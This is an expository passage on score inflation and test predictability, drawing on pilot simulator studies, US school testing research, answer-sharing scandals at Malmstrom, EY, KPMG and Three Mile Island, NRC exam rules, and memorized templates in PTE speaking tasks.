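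According to Geven, standard drills leave out the first step of handling a real emergency, which is working out what is wrong. If an instructor announces an engine failure, the pilot practices only the procedure that follows. "People don't just have these recognition skills," Geven said. "They need to be learned." A perfect score on the familiar version is good evidence that a pilot can carry out the procedure but poor evidence that the pilot will know when to use it. The engineer reviewing the pump plan is in a similar position if the utility always asks about the same kind of mistake, because it is much easier to find a mistake one has been told to look for than to notice that something is wrong.

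A rival explanation is that the pilots knew what to do but were too startled to do it. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* suggests that startle, surprise or both could account for the 747 results. If so, the familiar check would have correctly measured the pilots' knowledge but not their performance under stress.

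Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal Flight Events*, tested both ideas by recording heart rate, pupil size and eye movements. University students and private and commercial pilots flew a simulator through expected and unexpected engine failures and stalls, and did worse when the event was unexpected. During the unexpected engine failure, the pilots' hearts beat faster, their pupils widened, and their attention narrowed, as expected if they were startled. During the unexpected stall, however, their eye movements suggested that they had not recognized what was happening. Higher arousal was also not associated with worse performance. Startle does occur, but it probably doesn't fully explain the poor performance, at least in stalls.

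### Practicing without knowing what comes next

If predictable practice is part of the problem, less predictable practice should help. Dutch researchers tested this in 2018 with 20 airline pilots. They used a simulator that behaved like a light propeller plane with two engines, a type largely unfamiliar to the pilots. If one engine of such a plane fails, the other pushes the plane to one side. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and other control surfaces, but these become less effective as the plane slows down. Below about 80 knots, they can't keep the plane straight if the working engine is at full power.

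All the pilots practiced 14 short flights, which took about half an hour in total. They flew six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over the runway with a rudder failure, and four low passes with an engine failure. For the ten pilots in the control group, the researchers announced each failure and how to respond, and repeated the same version several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. For them, the researchers alternated the types of failure, and varied the timing, the wind and the side on which the failure occurred. They explained the problem after the first of every two flights. This group took longer to identify the failures during practice.

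The main test took place at a different simulated airport. During take-off the right engine gradually lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practiced both kinds of failure, but never together, and they had never practiced the landing that followed. To land safely they had to realize that slowing down in the usual way would cost them control. They could keep their speed up, or descend more steeply with little power, and it also helped to reduce power in the good engine. The results were as follows:

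| | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final stage with helpful uneven throttle | 46% | 18% |
| Own rating of how easy the problem was to understand (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |

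Three pilots in the control group reacted to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse. The two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they named the failures. Varied practice therefore seems to have helped in this test mainly by improving pilots' understanding of how power, speed and control affect one another, and less by helping them recognize failures faster.

Before the main test, the researchers surprised all the pilots with an unrelated problem, a speed indicator that gradually began to read too low. The groups handled it about equally well, so the varied practice had not simply made pilots better at coping with surprise. Before and after the practice, the pilots also landed in a crosswind with the rudder stuck, a problem the researchers had announced in advance. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they had to correct their course with the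 controls. From that landing alone, the researchers would have had no reason to think that one group was much better prepared than the other.

Each group had only ten pilots, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, though nine successes against two is unlikely to be luck. The test came soon after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit would last. It also combined surprise with variety, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

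Airline training has moved in this direction. By 2015, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, and the European and American regulators had all issued guidance or proposals on training pilots for startle and surprise, and this training was soon to become mandatory. By early 2019, US rules required airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls. The checks were slower to change. As of 2018, pilots still had to show competence on each type of aircraft in standardized scenarios. These let examiners hold every pilot to the same standard, but they also let pilots and instructors prepare for the particular scenarios in the check.

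## School tests and teaching to the test

In American schools, a whole organization can have a stake in students' test scores. During the 1980s, many states and districts began using achievement tests to hold teachers and principals accountable, which gave school systems a reason to learn what the tests contained and teach accordingly.

Teaching to the test often produces *score inflation*, a rise in scores on a familiar test that does not appear on a different test of the same content. A student's score can be inflated even if the student has never seen the questions and answers them honestly. In 1988 a critic named Cannell reported that almost every state and most districts described their students as above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

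### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and a similar one from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 students in 36 schools.

The scores are *grade equivalents*. A score of 3.7 is the national median for students in the seventh month of third grade, which is roughly when the district held its tests, and each tenth is one academic month. The median school scored as follows:

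| | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In the district's results, math scores fell when the test changed and recovered completely within three years. But on the old test, third-graders in 1990 scored about four months behind those in 1986.

Part of the drop in 1987 came from the *norms*, the national results that a publisher compares each student's results to. The new test's norms were seven years more recent, and harder. When the researchers converted the 1990 scores on the old test to newer norms, the math scores fell by another month or two. Harder norms therefore probably explain only part of the drop of more than five months in math. Koretz and colleagues presume that the rest occurred because students and teachers were less familiar with the new test.

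A real decline in math between 1986 and 1990 could also explain the lower scores on the old test, but not why the same students did better on the new test than on the old one in 1990. About 750 students took both. In math, the median student was at the 67th percentile nationally on the new test but only the 51st on the old one, a difference of seven academic months.

The evidence on reading is less consistent. The median student's grade equivalent was the same on both tests in 1990, and scores on the new test had hardly risen since its introduction, so the schools had apparently not learned how to prepare students for it. Scores on the old test had fallen by four months, which suggests that the schools had once known how to prepare students for that test.

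The gap also differed greatly between schools. In five of the 36, math scores were at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one, and in one school they were three years and three months lower. Some of this is noise, because the researchers tested only about 23 students per school and the new test's scale stretches out high scores. Even so, ranking the schools by the new test would partly have meant ranking them by how well they had prepared for it.

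The gap is unlikely to be due to students making less effort on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 students a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the real one. Scores differed by no more than one academic month, although practice from the earlier test could have hidden some of the effect of lower effort.

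Writing new questions was not enough to prevent inflation. The parallel form's questions were new to the students, yet their scores barely changed. Scores fell when the researchers also changed the type of question, using a test that covered the same content as the district's official test but included open-ended questions and questions with several right answers. Because such questions are harder for everyone, the researchers set the scale with students in two other districts that had not prepared intensively for the official test. After this adjustment, the district's students still scored 15 percentile points lower in math and 7 points lower in reading than on the official test.

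*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article critical of this research, objects that the district and its tests are not identified, and blames lax test security for inflated scores. The anonymity prevents anyone from checking the work, but it was a condition of access. Another district withdrew weeks before testing because of the political risk. Lax security is a weaker explanation here, because students who had mainly memorized leaked questions should have done noticeably worse on the parallel form.

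Researchers often compare results on state tests with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test for which schools rarely prepare students. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which gains on state tests were two to six times as large as gains on NAEP. In one state, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP.

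### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, treat score inflation as an instance of Campbell's law. They write that schools can inflate scores by influencing which students take the test, reallocating teaching time, coaching students or cheating.

*Reallocation* means shifting time and other resources toward the content on the test. To explain when this misleads people, Koretz and Béguin give each skill two weights. The *test weight* is how much the score changes when students improve slightly at that skill (the partial derivative of the score with respect to performance on the skill). The *inference weight* is how much the skill matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Reallocation inflates scores when teachers neglect skills with a low test weight but a high inference weight.

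Suppose parents care equally about algebra, geometry and statistics, but the state test covers only algebra and geometry, in equal parts. A school takes time from statistics and gives it to the other two:

| Share of questions students can answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 60% | 70% |
| Geometry | 60% | 70% |
| Statistics | 60% | 40% |
| State test score | 60% | 70% |
| Average of all three subjects | 60% | 60% |

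The students really are better at algebra and geometry. The ten-point gain is misleading only if people read it as progress in math as a whole.

Koretz and Béguin define *coaching* more narrowly than most people do, as teaching details of the test that don't matter to that conclusion. Their best example concerns the Pythagorean theorem, which says that the sides of a right triangle satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², where *c* is the longest side. Question writers usually choose triangles with whole-number sides, because students can't work out square roots by hand. A preparation book for Massachusetts's tenth-grade exam therefore recommended two ready-made ratios, 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, which students could scale up to fit the question.

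If a question gives the two shorter sides as 6 and 8, a coached student recognizes them as twice 3 and twice 4 and answers 10. If the sides are 6 and 7, the answer is the square root of 85, or about 9.2, and the ratios don't help. This kind of coaching makes even the score on Pythagorean theorem questions too high, whereas reallocation leaves a school with a geometry score that still reflects how much geometry its students know.

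Based on a statistical analysis of students' answers, Chicago's school district estimated that there had been substantial cheating by schools in 1.5 to 4.5 percent of classrooms, according to Chalkbeat's *As pressure grows to raise scores, how do districts spot cheating?* (2004). The district investigated at least 29 classrooms, and several teachers resigned.

The problem can be far larger in India. *Myths of official measurement* describes a retest in 283 primary and middle schools that used questions from an official test, with independent supervision and grading. Students had answered 64 percent of the math questions correctly on the official test but only 25 percent on the retest, which is what blind guessing would produce if each question had four options. In Hindi the figures were 72 and 38 percent. Reallocation and coaching can't explain these differences, because the questions were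 the same. Forgetting or lower effort may have contributed, but they probably don't fully explain gaps this large.

A retest with the same questions would not show whether the Massachusetts students who had memorized 3:4:5 understood the material, because the ratios would work again. Detecting coaching requires questions in an unfamiliar form, and detecting reallocation requires questions on content that the usual test leaves out.

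### Predictable tests

To reallocate time, teachers need to know what the test will leave out. In *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era*, Jennings and Bearak (2014) examined how often state tests covered each *standard*, a state's description of something students should learn. The tests were given under No Child Left Behind, a 2002 federal law that required annual testing and penalized schools that repeatedly missed their targets. Students did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of the state's test in earlier years. Jennings and Bearak took this as a sign that teachers had concentrated on the skills they expected to be tested.

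Test writers may also return most often to basic skills that students would have learned well anyway, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that teachers changed what they taught. Changes over time are more persuasive. Koretz and colleagues cite work by Shen, who found that schools, especially those with disadvantaged students, improved more on questions that were easier to teach to. They also cite an analysis of New York's math tests in which Black and Hispanic students narrowed the gap with white students by improving on predictably tested standards. Some of the apparent progress toward equality may therefore have been score inflation.

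New York's test questions were easy to predict because many of its standards were very narrow. One geometry standard, which was almost a test question itself, asked students to determine the relationships between pairs of angles when a line crosses two parallel lines. The researchers grouped several years of New York questions by standard and found recurring omissions and recurring ways of presenting the same material.

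Test makers have good reasons for some of this repetition. Scores are easier to compare across years when each year's questions closely resemble the last year's. Writing a new question on an old pattern is also cheaper than writing one from scratch. Koretz and Béguin describe work at ETS, the SAT's developer, on templates for producing nearly interchangeable questions. But the similarity also lets teachers and publishers work out what to drill.

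### Audit questions inside the real test

A separate test such as NAEP can reveal score inflation, but NAEP covers only three grades, is not given every year, and uses a different scale from the state tests. Students also may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed *self-monitoring assessments*, which place audit questions inside the real test. These questions cover what students should know but avoid the patterns that make the other questions predictable.

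Some audit questions cover content that the test usually omits. Others cover familiar content in an unfamiliar form, such as a right triangle whose sides are not all whole numbers, with a calculator provided for the square root. Research on the GRE, an American test for graduate school admission, provides some evidence that form matters. Math questions that shared both content and style with other questions were generally easier than those that shared only the content.

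Audit questions may be harder than regular ones, so the designer has to know how large the gap in scores would be without any preparation. Suppose students elsewhere, who have never prepared for a state's test, get 70 percent of its regular questions right and 60 percent of its audit questions. If the state's own students get 80 and 60 percent, about half of their 20-point gap is probably score inflation.

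Finding that baseline is difficult. If the state includes the audit questions from the test's first year, it can measure their difficulty before anyone has had time to prepare. But the designer doesn't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and the audit questions may become familiar, though rotating several sets reduces that risk. If the state waits a few years, the designer can study the preparation books and write better audit questions, but it is too late to measure the gap before preparation inflates it. Students in another state can provide a substitute baseline, although they may have followed a different curriculum and have little reason to try.

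Officials may also disagree about what a gap means. After Congress passed No Child Left Behind, a panel convened by NAEP's governing board concluded that any growth on NAEP, however small, should be enough to confirm growth on a state's test, partly because the two tests differed in format and difficulty. Koretz and Béguin object that the public wants to know whether students have learned math, and that math is usually useful only if students can apply it in more than one format. A gain that disappears when the format changes is therefore a reason to doubt the score.

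### The New York trials

Koretz and colleagues ran the first three trials of self-monitoring assessments in New York, with math tests in grades four, seven and eight. Over three years, scores on the state's eighth-grade test had risen nearly seven times as much as its NAEP scores had over four years, and state officials had publicly admitted that the results were misleading. The trials therefore tested whether audit questions could detect inflation that was already known.

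In one trial, the researchers put audit questions into a separate statewide field test. In another, they added up to four to each version of the real test. In the third, they used questions on previously untested standards, which the state had added to make its tests less predictable.

Because the researchers had no uninflated baseline, they compared groups of students. Teachers have the most to gain from students who scored just below the "proficient" mark the year before, since a small improvement can push them over it. If teachers give those students the most test preparation, their scores on regular questions should exceed their scores on audit questions by a wider margin than other students' scores do.

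The fourth-grade results supported this prediction. In all seven samples whose scores were reliable enough to analyze, the gap was significantly larger for students who had been just below the mark. In the trial with the most data, student poverty was also associated with a larger gap, but the effect was only about a third as large.

The other grades produced weaker evidence. Most of the seventh-grade audit questions were barely harder than the regular ones, probably because the researchers had changed too little. They had kept other features the same so that nothing irrelevant would cause a difference in scores. In one grade, the state's own revision may have made the regular questions unpredictable enough that the audit questions no longer stood out. A small gap can therefore mean either little inflation or poor audit questions, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

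The method also needs more audit questions than the researchers could use. With only a few per student, luck strongly affects each student's gap. The researchers could detect patterns across thousands of students but could not identify which individual scores were inflated.

### Preparing for a good test

Many educators reply that teaching to a test is fine if the test is good. As Blazar and Pollard (2017) describe the argument in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, if a test sets demanding tasks that resemble the ways students will use the material in real life, teachers who want high scores have a reason to teach it well. Brookings' *Teaching to the test* adds that the worry should mostly be limited to states with low-quality tests, and that teachers' responses to tests, where measured, have been relatively small.

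The argument is right about the incentive. If an exam regularly includes triangles with sides of 6 and 7, memorizing 3:4:5 is no longer enough, and teaching the theorem becomes the easier way to raise scores. Reallocating teaching time can also help if the time comes from something less important. But the same incentive can produce bad results. In *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Lorrie Shepard, who worked on the 1991 study, reports that when tests covered only simple skills, teachers did not spend time on more advanced thinking.

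A test must be unpredictable as well as good. Even an excellent exam can sample only a small part of a subject, and if it samples the same part every year, teachers can neglect the rest without lowering scores. Rigor alone may not improve teaching much. Blazar and Pollard found that test preparation in elementary school math classes was associated with somewhat less ambitious teaching, and their results cast doubt on the idea that a more rigorous test would change this.

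Pressure from tests sometimes produces learning that carries over to other tests. Under No Child Left Behind, students in schools at moderate risk of missing their targets scored 0.07 standard deviations higher on low-stakes reading exams than students in comparable schools that were well clear of the threshold. A gain of that size would move an average student from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. The estimate for math was 0.04. Schools had little reason to prepare students for these exams, so the reading gain was probably real, though small.

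A school system can't tell from high-stakes scores alone how much of a gain is of this kind. It also can't rely on trials run before the scores mattered. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for testing specialists, endorses Koretz's view that evidence gathered under low-stakes conditions isn't enough to justify using a test for accountability.

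## Workplace exams whose answers were shared

Missile officers, auditors and nuclear plant operators have all shared answers to exams they needed for their jobs. Most were already doing the work when they took the exam, and many may have known the material anyway, so it is hard to say how many passed without understanding it.

### Missile launch officers

The officers who would launch American nuclear missiles took a monthly knowledge test. They needed at least 90 percent to pass, according to Raatz (2014), writing for the Air Force. But near-perfect scores had come to matter for promotion, so an ambitious officer who could reliably get 93 percent without cheating still had a reason to cheat.

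At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, four junior officers known as "librarians" allegedly supplied many of the answers, according to PBS. They sent some by text message, including a photo of a classified answer. Other officers used the answers, or knew about the cheating and didn't report it.

The Air Force announced in January 2014 that it suspected 34 officers of cheating the previous August and September (Garamone, *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*). Two weeks later it had identified 92 people with some involvement. That was about half of the base's launch officers, who numbered roughly 190 according to *Cheating at Malmstrom* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2014). By the end of March the Air Force had concluded that 79 had cheated or known about the cheating (Jacobson, *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal*, 2014).

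Investigators discovered the cheating by accident when they found test material on officers' phones while looking into alleged drug use (Harper, 2014, *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*). The Air Force conceded in its report that the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Newstalk KGVO. Very high scores were unlikely to arouse suspicion at a base where everyone was trying to get them.

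Investigators put much of the blame on the culture that young officers joined. The officers had probably adopted standards that predated the current commanders, according to Observer-Reporter coverage of the findings. They did their first 100 days of missile training at a base in California, where instructors "conditioned" them to expect help on tests. Morale was also poor. None of the 15 trainees in a focus group wanted to be a missile officer.

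The Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom, and the colonel in charge of the missile wing resigned. None of them had taken part in the cheating. The report found fault with much more senior leaders, but the Air Force punished nobody outside the wing. The officers who had cheated or kept quiet faced penalties ranging from letters of counsel to court-martial.

Garamone reports in *Air Force addresses aspects of cheating scandal* that the Air Force also made its entire missile force take another test almost immediately, and set up teams to collect proposals from front-line staff. The most direct way to relieve the pressure for high scores would be to tell commanders only whether an officer had passed. An officer safely above 90 percent would then gain nothing from a perfect score, although one likely to fail would still be tempted to cheat.

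### Auditors

Investors rely on auditors to check companies' accounts. American auditors must pass exams to become Certified Public Accountants (CPAs) and to keep their licenses. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the audit firm EY $100 million because its staff had cheated on these exams and the firm had withheld evidence from investigators. According to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022), this was the agency's largest penalty ever against an audit firm.

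Between 2017 and 2021, 49 EY auditors sent or received answer keys for CPA ethics exams, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022). Hundreds more cheated on courses that CPAs must take to stay licensed. One of these courses covered a central part of an auditor's job, judging the errors found in a client's accounts.

EY had faced a similar problem from 2012 to 2015, when more than 200 of its auditors exploited a software flaw that let them pass exams with as little as one right answer. After a whistleblower reported the flaw, the firm punished those involved and put prominent warnings on its exams. Even so, staff in the Denver office were sharing answer keys in 2016. In June 2019, EY's US chair wrote to all American staff, warning them not to share answers and citing a $50 million penalty that the SEC had just imposed on a competitor, partly for exam cheating. After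 this message, 91 auditors requested, used or shared answer keys. Throughout this period, EY kept issuing warnings but added no new controls to detect cheating.

Many of the cheaters told EY's investigators they had known they were breaking the rules. They blamed their workload, or said they had failed the exam several times. Many colleagues who knew about the cheating but didn't report it said they hadn't realized sharing answers was cheating, or hadn't wanted to get anyone into trouble.

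EY's lawyers and senior managers also kept quiet. On the day of the chair's message, the SEC asked EY whether it had received any complaints about cheating, and an employee told a manager that a colleague had emailed them answers to an ethics exam. EY replied to the SEC the next day, describing five older matters, and gave the impression that the problem was over. By the following day, senior lawyers knew about the new tip, but EY never corrected its reply. The SEC learned of the cheating nine months later from another regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms.

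The competitor was KPMG. Its auditors had emailed one another images of their answers or handed over printouts, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). Junior staff did most of the sharing, but some partners who led audits asked their own subordinates for answers. One partner received answers from junior members of the same team on seven occasions and sent them answers on three, then denied it in a questionnaire. Nobody had reported the sharing to the firm's ethics hotline before the investigation began.

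Some KPMG auditors passed exams without needing the answers, by lowering the pass mark. Until November 2015, the web link to each exam contained its pass mark (for example, "MasteryScore=70"), and anyone could change the mark by editing the link. Twenty-eight auditors did this at least four times. Some passed with less than 25 percent of the answers right, which is no better than blind guessing if each question has four options.

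KPMG also cheated on the PCAOB's inspections of its audits. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined. The firm then hired a PCAOB official, who brought confidential information about planned inspections. In 2016, senior staff obtained the list of audits the PCAOB was going to inspect and had the paperwork for some of them revised after the audit reports had been issued. KPMG's inspection results improved substantially. Because the organization had preknowledge of the inspections, the better results were not evidence that its audits had improved. The $50 million penalty covered both this and the exam cheating.

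Cases followed in other countries. In 2021 the PCAOB fined KPMG Australia $450,000 over cheating on internal tests. KPMG Netherlands later paid a record PCAOB fine of $25 million after staff shared answers for five years and the firm misinformed regulators, according to Compliance Week's *KPMG Netherlands fined record $25M by PCAOB for exam cheating*.

KPMG Australia (2021) says it introduced clearer warnings and better monitoring in 2020. Some staff have since turned to chatbots instead of colleagues for answers. In February 2026, news outlets reported that the firm had fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat in a training course about using AI. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) says that the partner uploaded training materials to an AI platform and later had to redo the test. Outlook Business' *KPMG Australia Partner Fined $7,000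 for Using AI to Cheat in Training* adds that the partner, a registered company auditor, took the course in July 2025, and that the firm caught 27 other employees misusing AI in internal tests in the same financial year. The reports agree on the main facts, and KPMG gave the total of 28 people, including the partner, to the *Australian Financial Review*.

The firm found these cases with monitoring tools it introduced in 2024, according to HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*. Such tools matter more for detecting chatbot use than shared answer keys, because an employee who asks a chatbot has no accomplice who might confess or keep the messages. If the tools cover only the firm's own computers, they will miss anyone who photographs a question with a personal phone, so the true number may be much higher than 28.

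### Operators at Three Mile Island

In March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the other reactor shut until a licensing board had decided whether the company could run it safely. The operators had to take new licensing exams in April 1981, and two of them cheated.

The NRC's *Partial Initial Decision* (1982) refers to the two as O and W. Both were shift supervisors, in charge of the reactor and responsible for directing the first response to an emergency. Most of their answers on the NRC exams were identical or nearly so. The board also found that two control room operators, G and H, had cooperated on the company's weekly quizzes, and that the plant's operating engineer had given an answer to a candidate during the NRC exam.

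The company gave some quizzes as take-home exams, often supervised the others poorly, and never specifically told operators not to cheat. Some crews answered quizzes as a group because their training encouraged them to work as a team. The NRC conceded that it had also been lax in supervising its own exam.

Outside consultants and the parties to the case searched the written answers for suspicious similarities. G and H had defined Bernoulli's equation, which describes the energy of a flowing fluid, in almost the same words, with the same misplaced comma. They had also listed the same long series of valves in the same order, and that order did not appear in any training material. G explained that they had studied together, sorted the valves by importance and memorized the result. This was plausible, since other witnesses confirmed that all but one of the items were in order of importance. But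 H, who had not been allowed to hear G's testimony, thought the list was sorted mainly by system and couldn't remember why. The board concluded that they had cooperated during the quiz.

Matching answers weren't always a sign of cheating. G and H also gave nearly the same answer to a question about the natural circulation of cooling water, but so did two operators whom nobody suspected. The board decided that all four had probably memorized the same training material. Memorizing it was honest, but an examiner can learn little more about an operator's understanding from a memorized answer than from a copied one.

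In an older case, from 1979, the supervisor of operations at the damaged reactor handed in O's work to renew a license. The station manager knew this but still certified to the NRC that the supervisor had requalified, and a company vice president agreed to the certification. The NRC's *Recent Felony Conviction for Cheating on Reactor Operator Requalification Tests* reports that in 1984 a federal court convicted a former supervisor of operations at that reactor of two felonies for cheating on a requalification test.

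Gary Milhollin, the law professor who heard the evidence for the board, found the overall integrity of the operating staff inadequate. The board disagreed, pointing out that some thirty to forty licensed employees had not cheated although they easily could have. It also argued that candidates had good reason to take the company's tests honestly, because they needed to find out whether they were ready for the NRC's exam. This argument works only if the NRC's exam is well supervised, and the one in April 1981 was not.

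In October 1981 the NRC examined all the candidates again, under the strictest conditions it had ever used. Enough of them apparently passed to staff the plant. The board did not find the operators incompetent. It recommended a $100,000 penalty for the company but allowed the restart.

### Exam rules for nuclear operators today

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now forbids applicants, operators and plant owners from compromising its exams. Its regulation *Integrity of examinations and tests* (10 CFR 55.49) covers any activity that affected whether an exam was given fairly and consistently, or would have done so if nobody had noticed. It applies "regardless of intent", so an instructor who gives away a topic by accident has also compromised the exam. This matters because plants have been allowed to write their own exams, subject to NRC approval, under a rule published in the Federal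 Register (1999).

The detailed rules are in the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021). Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues (2021) prepared the current edition, which has applied to exams since March 2022. Applicants for a reactor operator license answer 75 written questions, and applicants for a senior operator license answer 25 more. They must also carry out tasks in the plant or a simulator, where examiners can ask follow-up questions.

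Exam writers choose the written topics at random from a catalog of what operators should know and be able to do. One method in the standards is to draw numbered tokens from a container. The writers must cover every system or emergency in a group once before repeating any, and they normally leave out topics with low importance ratings. Applicants therefore know what they have to learn but not which parts will be tested. This protects against the problem in New York's math tests, which left out the same material year after year.

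Anyone at the plant who will see details of the exam must first sign a security agreement, then sign again after the exam to confirm that they told nobody. In between, they normally may not teach, coach or grade the applicants. They also can't give general hints such as "Exam B will not overlap with Exam A", or say how many of the practical tasks come from the question bank.

The overlap rules cover several ways applicants could have already seen a question. Near the end of training, plants give applicants a practice test called an audit exam and must keep it from revealing what is in the real one. They can have separate teams write the two exams, or certify that no question appears in both. For exams at different plants, the risk under NRC guidance depends partly on how close together the exams are in time and place. Exams given one month apart at plants with the same owner, 20 miles from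 each other, are a greater risk than exams given eight months apart at plants 2,000 miles from each other.

Exam writers may take questions from a bank, but they can reuse only a limited number unchanged. Some plants have open banks, like the FAA's old pilot question bank, but they may not add an exam's new or modified questions until everyone has taken it. Reviewers mark each question as taken from the bank, modified or new, and as testing either fundamental knowledge or a higher level of thinking. In one NRC review, seven of the first eight questions came from the bank, including one that the reviewer refused to count as "significantly modified". Reviewers also accept some questions from recent exams. The NRC's *Written Examination Review Worksheet* for another exam records that a reviewer noticed a question from a fairly recent NRC exam and objected only to a change in its difficulty rating.

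Seven of those first eight questions also counted as higher-level. But applicants who have already seen a question that requires analysis may be able to answer it from memory, as with the flight-planning problems in the old pilot bank. A high share of higher-level questions is therefore useful mainly if applicants haven't seen the questions before.

Reviewers catch many flaws before anyone takes the exam. On one exam, an NRC reviewer objected that a question about which generator powers which pump seemed too obvious, because pump 2-1 went with generator 2-1 and pump 2-2 with generator 2-2. The same reviewer rejected two wrong options that could not logically be true, and replaced a question that overlapped with a simulator scenario. On another version of the NRC's *Written Examination Review Worksheet*, reviewers must flag questions that have no link to the job or that test details operators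 don't need to memorize. Operators at Three Mile Island complained about similar problems in 1981.

These reviews are good evidence that examiners enforce the rules, but only indirect evidence that the rules prevent false passes. The NRC already labels questions as bank or new, so it could test this by comparing applicants' scores on the two kinds. Experienced operators from plants with a different bank could provide the baseline.

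### Pressure, relevance and missing knowledge

People sometimes excuse cheating on workplace exams by saying that the exam has little to do with the job. The evidence for this is strongest at Three Mile Island, where some operators testified that the questions didn't fairly test their ability to run the plant, and many resented having to retake the exams. Milhollin partly agreed, because some of the official answers were obsolete and some questions required too much memorization. EY's auditors mostly gave other reasons, such as being too busy to study or having failed the exam several times, and people who cheat for those reasons may still consider the subject important.

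The auditors who had repeatedly failed are the clearest case of people lacking the knowledge being tested, unless the exams were badly written. In the Three Mile Island case, G could not reproduce or explain the answer about Bernoulli's equation when testifying, though forgetting may partly explain this. The KPMG auditors who passed with under 25 percent either didn't know the material or didn't try. Cheating at Malmstrom is weaker evidence of ignorance, because officers who knew enough to pass still had a reason to want a higher score.

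When employees share an exam's answers, a pass is no longer evidence that someone knows the material, even if most cheaters do, because those who don't know it pass too. The firm may still be right that most of its staff know the material, but it can't use the exam to find those who don't.

Penalties for failing make an answer key more tempting. KPMG auditors who failed an exam three times could not do audit work until they passed, and staff understood that failing could also reduce their pay. The ban on audit work protects clients from auditors who don't know the rules, so a firm has good reason to keep it. The threat of lower pay adds pressure without directly protecting anyone, and a firm could drop it, as in the blameless audits some people have proposed for AI companies.

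## Rehearsed answers in spoken examinations

A shared answer is less useful to someone who also has to explain it, as operator G at Three Mile Island found when testifying. Teachers and employers who distrust written tests therefore often turn to spoken ones. Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University, told Fortune (2026) that instructors now want to look students in the eye and ask whether they know the material. But people can memorize speeches too, and candidates in English tests often do.

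### Memorized templates in English tests

Universities and immigration authorities use tests such as IELTS, TOEFL and PTE Academic to judge applicants' English. In the speaking part of IELTS, a human examiner interviews the candidate. In PTE Academic, which the education company Pearson runs, candidates speak to a computer that asks no follow-up questions, so a rehearsed answer is more likely to succeed.

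One PTE task, Describe Image, gives candidates 25 seconds to study an image and 40 seconds to describe it. They don't know beforehand what the image will show, but it will most likely be a graph, table or pie chart, so some candidates memorize a *template*, a speech that suits almost any chart and has gaps for the labels.

Pearson's *PTE Academic Describe Image Test Tips* (2024) includes an example about a chart of dolphin and whale sightings in a bay from 2017 to 2020. One candidate calls the chart "a very informative and interesting picture", reads out the years and the animals' names, and adds that the data is "increasing and decreasing to different levels". Pearson rates this answer very poor. Another candidate says only one sentence but mentions that whale sightings outnumbered dolphin sightings in nearly every year, and Pearson rates that answer average.

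The no-source baseline helps explain the difference. The first candidate could have given the whole speech, apart from the labels, without seeing the chart, whereas the second had to compare the numbers.

A template can still sound good, since people tend to speak smoothly when they recite something they have practiced. Pearson therefore scores content first, according to its *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*. It treats memorized material as irrelevant to the question and gives irrelevant answers zero for content. The computer then doesn't score pronunciation or fluency, so the candidate gets zero for the task.

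The rule requires a judgment about how much memorized material is too much. Pearson teaches candidates to organize their answers into an introduction, main points, other details and a conclusion. Learning that outline is legitimate preparation, because the candidate still has to find the main points in the chart. Opening with a stock sentence and then describing the chart well falls between legitimate preparation and reciting a memorized answer.

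In August 2025, Pearson changed its scoring and added two speaking tasks, which its *Updates to PTE Academic* describes. In one, candidates listen to three people talking for up to three minutes and then have two minutes to summarize the discussion. A template can supply phrases such as "the first speaker argued", but the candidate has to get the argument itself from the discussion.

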